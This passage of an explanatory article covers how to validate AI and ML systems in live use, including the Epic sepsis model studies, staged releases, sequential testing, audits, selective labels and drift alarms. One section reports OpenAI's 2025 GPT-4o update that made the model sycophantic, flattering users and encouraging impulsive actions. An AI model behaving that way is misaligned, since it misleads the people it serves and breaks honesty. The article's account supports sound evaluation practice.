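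*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of Epic's sepsis model, with a total of 922,754 cases, and found an average AUC of 0.65. It attributes nearly all the variation between the studies' results to real differences rather than chance. Epic's model for predicting unplanned readmissions came much closer to its reported performance, with an average AUC of 0.70 in outside studies against the 0.73 that Epic reported. The sepsis model shows how large the gap between reported and outside performance can be, but it may not be typical even of Epic's products.

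Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it in live use on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Each system had first adjusted the model to its own past patients. To compare them, the researchers set the cut-off in each system so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score:

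| Health system | AUC | Cut-off needed | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases the study had to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

This time the AUC was close to or above Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, but a hospital needs to know more than the AUC. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of these cases if it used Emory's cut-off of 37, and Emory would get more false alarms if it used Michigan's cut-off of 14.

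The last column depends on the hospital as well as the model. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis before the scores were considered usable. If those patients are counted as missed, the model would catch only about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan (0.70 × 60%). Faster laboratory results could raise that figure without any change to the model.

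The number of alarms also depends on what counts as an alarm. The table counts each patient once, but the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. If staff checked every score above the cut-off, they would check 21 to 35 scores for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

Even these live figures may be too favourable. An alarm can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis required both, so a false alarm could be counted as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model arrived, which makes a large bias of this kind less likely. They did not measure whether the alarms saved lives.

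### Ranking systems correctly

Offline scores can correctly rank two systems even when the scores themselves are inaccurate. Epic's revised sepsis model outperformed the original both in Epic's own figures and in live data from all four health systems, although the original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across them.

The strongest evidence comes from Amazon's product search. In *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared 114 pairs of ranking models by mixing each pair's results in one list and counting what customers bought. They then checked whether 36 offline metrics, calculated on about two million recent searches, gave the better score to the model that won the live comparison. The live difference was statistically significant in 101 pairs, and the best metrics matched the live result in 98 of those (97%,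 with a 95% interval from about 92% to 99%).

One of the best metrics agreed with the live result in nine of the other 13 pairs, which is hardly better than guessing. The live winner was uncertain in those pairs, so offline metrics may be no worse than the experiment at picking the better model. Many models also appeared in more than one pair, so the 97% is probably less certain than its interval implies.

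The choice of metric made a large difference. Metrics based on what customers had bought predicted the winner most often. Those based on an estimated probability of purchase predicted it in only 66% to 78% of the 101 pairs, even though they generally showed more statistically significant differences between models offline. These metrics were very precise, but they measured something less closely related to sales.

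Amazon's 97% and Booking.com's near-zero correlation are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Amazon's researchers asked only which model would win, using fresh searches and metrics close to the outcome they wanted. Booking.com's researchers asked whether larger offline gains brought larger business gains, across different products and with metrics that were often less closely related to bookings.

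A team can also run an experiment to find out which offline metrics matter for its own product. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (Wilm and Normann, 2025) describes a large trial at OTTO, a German online shop, in which one model served several groups of customers at once, with a different balance of offline metrics for each group. Some of those metrics matched changes in clicks, purchases after a click and units sold.

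The logs of recommendation systems record users' reactions only to the items they saw, so a new system that recommends good items users had not seen may get no credit for them. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) examines how such sparse and biased records affect offline comparisons.

Ranking two versions of a system is easier than measuring how correct each one is, because harder cases lower both scores. If two versions of the claims classifier score 94% and 92% offline and each loses six points in use, the offline test picked the better version, but both miss the 90% requirement.

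The insurer can check how well its own metric ranks versions by recording, for each release, whether the version that scored better offline also did better in use. If the metric were right in 18 of 20 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 70% to 97%, so even several years of releases would leave considerable doubt.

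## Releasing in stages and checking correctness in operation

The insurer can look for these gaps while mistakes are still cheap, by giving a new version responsibility in steps.

| Stage | What it can establish | What it cannot establish | Evidence for going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Correctness on current inputs, speed, technical faults | How people react to the outputs | A judged random sample passes the same test as before release |
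| Human approval | Which drafts people can use, and what they change | How the system does without review | The drafts meet the limit before anyone edits them |
| Canary release | Whether there is a large failure in live use | Whether there is a small one | The planned number of users, with no stop rule triggered |
| A/B test | The average effect on the outcomes measured | Effects that are rare, late or unmeasured | An interval that rules out an unacceptable loss |
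| Full release | Whether correctness lasts | Whether another version would now do better | Regular audits that stay above the limit |

Not every product needs all five stages. A drafting tool for staff can stay at the human approval stage permanently, and a system with few users will never support a useful A/B test.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, which medical researchers call silent evaluation, the new version processes live inputs but nobody acts on its outputs. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British hospital AI system that began this way. Radiologists could not see its outputs, which evaluators reviewed afterwards to choose settings and prepare the safety documents.

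Both versions of the insurer's classifier can process the same live claims, so the team can use the paired comparison described earlier and have handlers judge only the claims on which the versions disagree. To check the new version against the 90% limit, the team also needs a random sample of all claims. The run should be long enough to include month-end and, if possible, a storm.

Silent running can test accuracy on incoming cases, reliability, speed and compatibility with real data, according to *High Time for Pathology AI*, but cannot directly show whether a tool saves time. It also works badly for conversations because customers respond to the old assistant's replies, so the team can judge the new assistant only one reply at a time. An agent that updates records has to work on a copy of them, where some faults will not appear.

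*Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites an earlier review which found that hospitals run silent trials in very different ways and have no formal guidance for them. A team therefore has to write its own pass rule. The simplest option is to reuse the rule from the offline test, such as 462 right out of 500.

### Human approval of each output

At the next stage, the assistant drafts letters and handlers decide what to send. The team can record which drafts handlers send unchanged, edit or discard, but these records are a poor measure of correctness. A handler may rewrite a correct letter because of its tone, or approve a wrong one without noticing the error.

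*Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British family doctors who use AI to write up consultations. Of the 141 users, 41% corrected nearly all of the generated notes, though about half of all users considered the errors minor or insignificant. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots made little use of AI-drafted replies to patients and nearly always edited the ones they sent. Raters in other studies often judged such drafts to be as good as clinicians' own replies.

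The opposite error, approving a wrong output, is more dangerous. *Augmentation or erosion* summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures may not carry over to a real product, but they suggest that even an expert reviewer who sees the AI's output is not an independent check on it.

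To measure the effect of approval, the insurer can have a second handler judge a random sample of the assistant's original drafts without seeing what the first handler did. Suppose 360 of 400 drafts (90%) are right, and the first handlers corrected 30 of the 40 wrong ones. If the handlers added no errors of their own, 97.5% of the letters customers received were right. Removing the approval step would raise the share of wrong letters from 2.5% to 10%. The decision to remove it should therefore depend on the 90% accuracy of the drafts, not the 97.5% that the team would probably have reported.

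### Canary release and A/B tests

A canary release removes the approval step for a small random share of users. Its main purpose is to limit harm. If a new version fails ten percentage points more often than the old one, a canary release to 500 users produces 50 extra failures, while a release to all 10,000 produces 1,000.

The price is a weak test. To detect a difference d in a rate p with 80% power at the 5% level, a team needs roughly this many users in each of two equal groups:

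n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Suppose 10% of customers who start a claim online complete it without help, and the team hopes a new assistant will raise this to 11%. It needs 16 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.01² = 14,400 customers in each group. (A fuller calculation gives about 14,750.) With 10,000 customers a week, the way the team splits them matters a great deal:

| Share of customers given the new version | Difference detectable in one week | Time to detect a one-point difference |
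|---|---|---|
| 5% (canary) | 3.9 points | 15 weeks |
| 50% (A/B test) | 1.7 points | 3 weeks |

A one-week canary would therefore probably catch a fall in the completion rate from 10% to 6% but usually miss a fall to 9%. The rule of three applies to failures that should hardly ever happen. If none of 500 canary letters reveals another customer's details, the true rate of such disclosures could still be as high as 0.6%.

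Canaries work best when failures are frequent and immediately visible. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes a release at Netflix in which a bug stopped some devices from playing videos. A sequential test compared the rates of successful plays on the new and old versions and detected the fault in 11 seconds, whereas the company's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more. A mistake in a letter about an insurance policy produces no such signal, and the customer may not discover it for months.

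An A/B test splits users more evenly and runs long enough to measure smaller effects. Because the test assigns users to versions at random, a difference in outcomes too large to be explained by chance is due to the version. The insurer should assign each customer, rather than each letter, to a version, so that nobody gets both versions in one exchange, and analyse the results by customer.

An A/B test can also measure correctness if handlers judge a random sample of letters from each group. With 500 judged letters per group, it has 80% power only for differences of just over five percentage points or more. Shadow running detects smaller differences in correctness with the same amount of judging, because both versions answer the same letters. The A/B test is better for showing what customers do next.

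### Why daily checks raise false alarms

Few teams will wait three weeks without looking at the results. But if they check every day and stop at the first p-value below 0.05, they will wrongly find a difference between two equally good versions more than 5% of the time. The measured difference fluctuates as data arrive. A single test at the end has a 5% chance of a false positive, while daily testing produces one if the difference is significant on any day, even if it would no longer have been significant the next day.

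With unlimited checking, an ordinary test will eventually show a difference that does not exist. Ten equally spaced checks raise the false-alarm rate to about 19%. Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 comparisons of identical versions and checked after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 from each version. Two ordinary tests produced 64 and 57 false alarms, while the researchers' own sequential test produced none.

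If the team knows in advance when it will look at the data, it can use a group sequential design. The simplest version, named after the statistician Stuart Pocock, uses the same threshold at every look, and that threshold is stricter than for a single look. For ten looks and a total false-positive risk of 5%, the difference has to be at least 2.56 standard errors from zero, instead of the 1.96 required for a single look.

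*Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) describes a design of this kind developed at Meta. Each day from the fifth onwards, the design calculates the probability that the experiment would pass if it ran to its planned end, and stops it early if that probability is very high or very low. On about 2,000 past experiments, the average running time fell from 14 days to 8, although an undecided experiment could run for 17. The design also accounts for the same users returning each day, because each new day then adds less information than a day of new users would. It allows a 10% risk of launching a change that does nothing, twice the risk in the insurer's requirement.

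### A confidence sequence the team can check at any time

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each moment of the test, built so that all of them together contain the true value with 95% probability. The team can look as often as it likes and stop whenever it likes. Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, give a formula that Adobe built into its testing software. For outcomes that are either failures or not, it simplifies to

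(p₁ − p₀) ± k × √(V/n)

V = (n/n₀)p₀ + (n/n₁)p₁ − (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the failure rates of the old and new versions, n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of users in each group, and n is their total. The multiplier k replaces the usual 1.96:

k = √[ 2 × (1 + 1/x) × ln(√(x + 1) / 0.05) ]

The method has a tuning constant that the team must fix before the test. Setting x to 8 times the share of planned users seen so far makes the interval about as narrow as possible at the planned end:

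| Share of planned users seen | k |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.85 |
| 25% | 3.26 |
| 50% | 3.08 |
| 100% | 3.04 |
| 200% | 3.06 |

Suppose the insurer counts a reply as a failure if the customer has to write again about the same matter, and plans a test with 20,000 customers, half on each version. At the end, the failure rate is 10% for the old version and 11.5% for the new one. V is 0.43, √(V/n) is 0.0046, and the interval for the difference is 1.5 ± 1.4 percentage points. The interval excludes zero, so the new version is worse. If it had excluded zero after 6,000 customers, the team could have stopped then.

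The team should use this version of the formula with failure rates, not success rates. Entering the success rates, 90% and 88.5%, describes the same results but makes the interval nearly three times as wide. The guarantee is approximate and needs large samples, so the team should wait for at least a few dozen failures in each group before its first look.

Maharaj and colleagues found that their confidence sequence, which lets teams check results at any time, needs two to three times as many users as a single test of the ideal size to have the same power. In 2,089 real experiments, an ordinary test with repeated checks found 901 significant differences, and the confidence sequence found 596. They present the gap as evidence that repeatedly checking an ordinary test is misleading, but some of the extra findings were probably real effects that the confidence sequence had too little data to confirm.

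A confidence sequence, which stays valid however long the monitoring runs, is the better tool for a rollback alarm because the alarm has no planned end. For an A/B test with a fixed end, Perini and colleagues are right that this indefinite validity is wasteful, since it guards against looks at the data that will never happen.

Stopping early also exaggerates the result, because a test tends to stop when chance has inflated the difference. If an A/B test stops on its sixth day with a measured gain of three points, the team should expect a smaller gain after release.

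### A staged release that missed a failure

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's written standard for its models discourages such replies, so they were wrong by the company's definition.

The update had gone through several of the stages above. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline evaluations generally looked good, and a small A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the evaluation and A/B test results and released the update on 24 and 25 April to everyone using ChatGPT, about 500 million people each week.

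By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test would not have helped, because the test measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between replies and usage, and people often like being agreed with. Adding users would only have made OpenAI surer that people liked the update. The testers had noticed the fault, but the release process had no step for measuring what they suspected. A team could write 200 messages in which the user is plainly mistaken and count how often each version agrees with the user. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch on warnings like the testers', even when A/B results look good.

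Anthropic had a similar experience in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its programming agent. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three separate changes. One was an instruction to keep answers short, which passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations only after the release, and one of them showed a 3% drop. Another change introduced a bug that made the agent repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Code reviews, automated tests and use by the company's own staff did not catch the bug, and it stayed live for 15 days.

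Each change affected different users at different times, so the early complaints looked like normal variation. Faults like this are hard to see in an average. If a fault reaches 2% of the insurer's letters and spoils half of those, overall correctness falls by one point, say from 90% to 89%. Detecting that drop would require judging roughly 14,400 letters from each version, at €43,200 per version. It is much cheaper to split the results by the parts of the system that could fail separately, such as the server, the type of letter or the length of the exchange.

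### Auditing live outputs

After release, the best way to measure correctness in operation is to have people judge a random sample of live outputs. For a rate near 90%, a margin of error of ±3 percentage points requires about 400 letters. The insurer could judge 100 letters a week, for €300, and combine the results from each four-week period.

If the assistant's true rate of correct letters were exactly 90%, about 4% of audits would have 349 or fewer correct letters out of 400. The team can therefore raise an alarm whenever the count is 349 or lower. If the true rate fell to 86%, an audit would have a 78% chance of triggering the alarm. At 92%, false alarms would be very rare.

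*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* gives an idea of the effort involved in checking. Over two months, 31 physicians used an AI tool to draft 7,545 notes. They checked 356 of them for omissions, invented content and two other types of error, and rated how much harm each error could do. A random sample of that size gives a margin of error of about five percentage points at most. That margin is unreliable if physicians choose which notes to check, because the notes they choose may not be representative.

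The team can narrow the interval by running an LLM judge on every letter and using the audited letters to correct the judge's results, as in prediction-powered inference. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) extends this approach to continuous checking. Its method requires the team to know each output's chance of being audited.

### Late and selective labels

Some labels, such as complaints, arrive without an audit, but late. Suppose half of all complaints arrive within two weeks and the rest within three months. A version released two weeks ago with complaints about 2% of its letters looks better than an old version with 3%, but it is on course to reach 4% once the remaining complaints arrive. The team should compare versions only on letters of the same age.

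Other labels never arrive. When the classifier approves a claim for immediate payment, nobody investigates it, so the insurer learns the correct label mainly for claims the classifier flagged. Statisticians call these selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that the same thing happens with bail, because a court can observe reoffending only among the defendants it releases.

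When labels are selective, meaning that only some cases have them, a model can perform well on the labeled cases and worse than guessing on the rest. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs) and predict which patients needed a procedure to open or bypass a blocked artery. That label existed only for patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test. Among tested patients, the models had an AUC of 0.74 to 0.77. Among untested patients, their AUC for predicting serious heart problems within 30 days was 0.38 to 0.48, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

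A patient with a normal-looking ECG usually gets the invasive test only if something else is worrying, such as severe symptoms. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore go with disease, and a model trained on them can learn that link, which doesn't hold for everyone else. Part of the drop may also come from measuring outcomes differently in the two groups, since untested patients have no test result. But Schubert and colleagues trained a model on types of heart attack that show clearly on an ECG, and it kept an AUC of about 0.7 among untested patients.

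A team can estimate how many cases a classifier misses by investigating a random sample of those that would normally go unchecked. Suppose an insurer's classifier flags 1,000 of 10,000 claims, and investigators find that 600 of those are doubtful. The insurer pays the other 9,000 but also investigates 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds six doubtful ones. That rate of 2% implies about 180 missed claims, so the classifier caught 600 of about 780 doubtful claims, a recall of 77%. The 95% confidence interval for the 2% rate gives a recall between about 61% and 88%. Without the random sample, the insurer would know that 60% of the flagged claims were doubtful but could not estimate recall.

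Lenders and courts cannot always do this, because approving random applicants or releasing random defendants has obvious drawbacks. It is feasible for an insurer because an extra investigation adds only expense and some delay.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A classifier usually attaches a probability to each decision. If those probabilities are calibrated, meaning that decisions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, their average estimates the classifier's accuracy without any human judging. If the classifier decides 700 claims with 95% confidence and 300 with 70%, its estimated accuracy is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 70% = 87.5%.

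A model's raw confidence is usually too high. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) note that the problem is often worse when one class, such as fraud, is much rarer than another. Their tool uses labelled cases to recalibrate the confidence separately for each class before averaging it.

Most of these methods share a more serious weakness. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that they allow the mix of inputs to change but assume that the relation between inputs and right answers stays the same. In the earlier example, the insurer's new policy cut accuracy on home claims from 80% to 77%. The classifier's confidence would not have changed, so the estimate would have stayed at 80%.

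For language models that write out answers, the team can also ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. Across 36 combinations of models and datasets, *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that answers with higher agreement were more likely to be correct. But this check misses any mistake that the model makes every time.

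*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) used simulations to measure the error in estimating a category's share of items from repeated model judgments alone, without labels. The estimate was 21 percentage points too high when the judgments separated the two categories only weakly, and 30 points too high when they tended to favor the wrong category. Labeling 10% of the items removed nearly all of the bias. A label-free estimate is therefore useful for deciding when to run an extra audit, but a team should not use one as the basis for releasing or keeping a system.

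### Drift alarms

Drift alarms compare recent inputs with a reference set and go off when the two differ too much. A common measure is the population stability index, or PSI. The team divides a feature, such as the amount claimed, into ten bands that each hold a tenth of the reference cases, and calculates

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the share of reference cases in band i and aᵢ is the share of recent ones. By convention, a value above 0.2 sets off the alarm.

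This threshold ignores the size of the sample. With ten bands and a large reference set, PSI averages about 9/n when nothing has changed. For 50 claims a day that is 0.18, already close to the alarm line. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with no drift at all:

| Records per day | Days with a false PSI alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
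| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the whole distribution of a feature, raised less than one false alarm in 30 days at every size. It detected drift on up to 90% of days, though the largest simulated drift added 20 years to people's ages. Another method hardly ever raised a false alarm but missed nearly all the drift.

Singh concludes that a Bonferroni correction leads to fewer false alarms but more missed drift. That trade-off exists in theory, but the published false-alarm counts are the same with and without the correction, so this experiment doesn't demonstrate it.

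A team can set the threshold by running the detector on past months in which audits found no problem, and choosing a level that would have raised, say, one alarm a quarter. Even with a good threshold, the detector measures inputs, not correctness. It will go off when home claims increase, whether or not the classifier handles them well, and it won't go off when a policy change alters the right answers. The sensible response to an alarm is to judge more cases.

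### Writing rollback and re-approval rules in advance

If a team doesn't decide what counts as a serious fault until one appears, it will be tempted to wait for more data. Perini and colleagues show that if a test reaches its threshold for abandoning a change and the team lets it continue, the change gets more chances to pass by luck, and the guaranteed error rate no longer holds. They recommend letting software stop the test, with exceptions only for data problems the team listed beforehand.

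For the insurer's assistant, the rules might be:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| One letter reveals another customer's details | Switch the assistant off; handlers write all letters |
| The confidence sequence shows more failures than with the old version | Return to the old version automatically |
| 349 or fewer of 400 audited letters are right | Return to human approval within a day |
| A drift alarm goes off | Judge 200 extra letters of the kind that has changed within a week |
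| The model, prompt or document search changes | Repeat the offline test, shadow run and canary |
| The insurer's policy wording changes | Handlers write the affected letters while the team corrects the test labels and repeats the offline test |

None of these triggers requires knowing the cause. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the bug in its agent. A trigger based on a measured drop could have fired sooner if the company had been measuring the affected sessions separately.

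Rolling back to the old version isn't always safe. If the policy has changed, the old version will make the same mistakes as the new one, so the affected letters go to handlers instead, as the table shows. A rollback also doesn't correct letters that customers have already received, so the team has to log which version wrote each letter in order to find and correct them. The team should also rehearse the rollback and time it, since OpenAI's took a day.

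Rules for returning a repaired version to service need as much care as rules for withdrawing one. In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) propose a two-step rule for their company's software. The repaired version must first beat the current one by a statistically significant margin on stored cases, and then take about 10% of live traffic. If its live scores "hold or improve", it replaces the current version. However, scores can appear to hold because the test is too small to detect a fall, as the planning figures for the canary show.

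A second weakness of their worked example, which uses invented figures for an insurer, is that the repaired agent goes on to the canary without meeting the required 90% correctness. The repair raises correctness from 72% to 88% on 50 test cases, so the agent is much better than the version it replaces but still falls short. The re-approval rule should therefore include the original specification limit too. If neither version meets the limit, the better one can run only with handlers approving its work.
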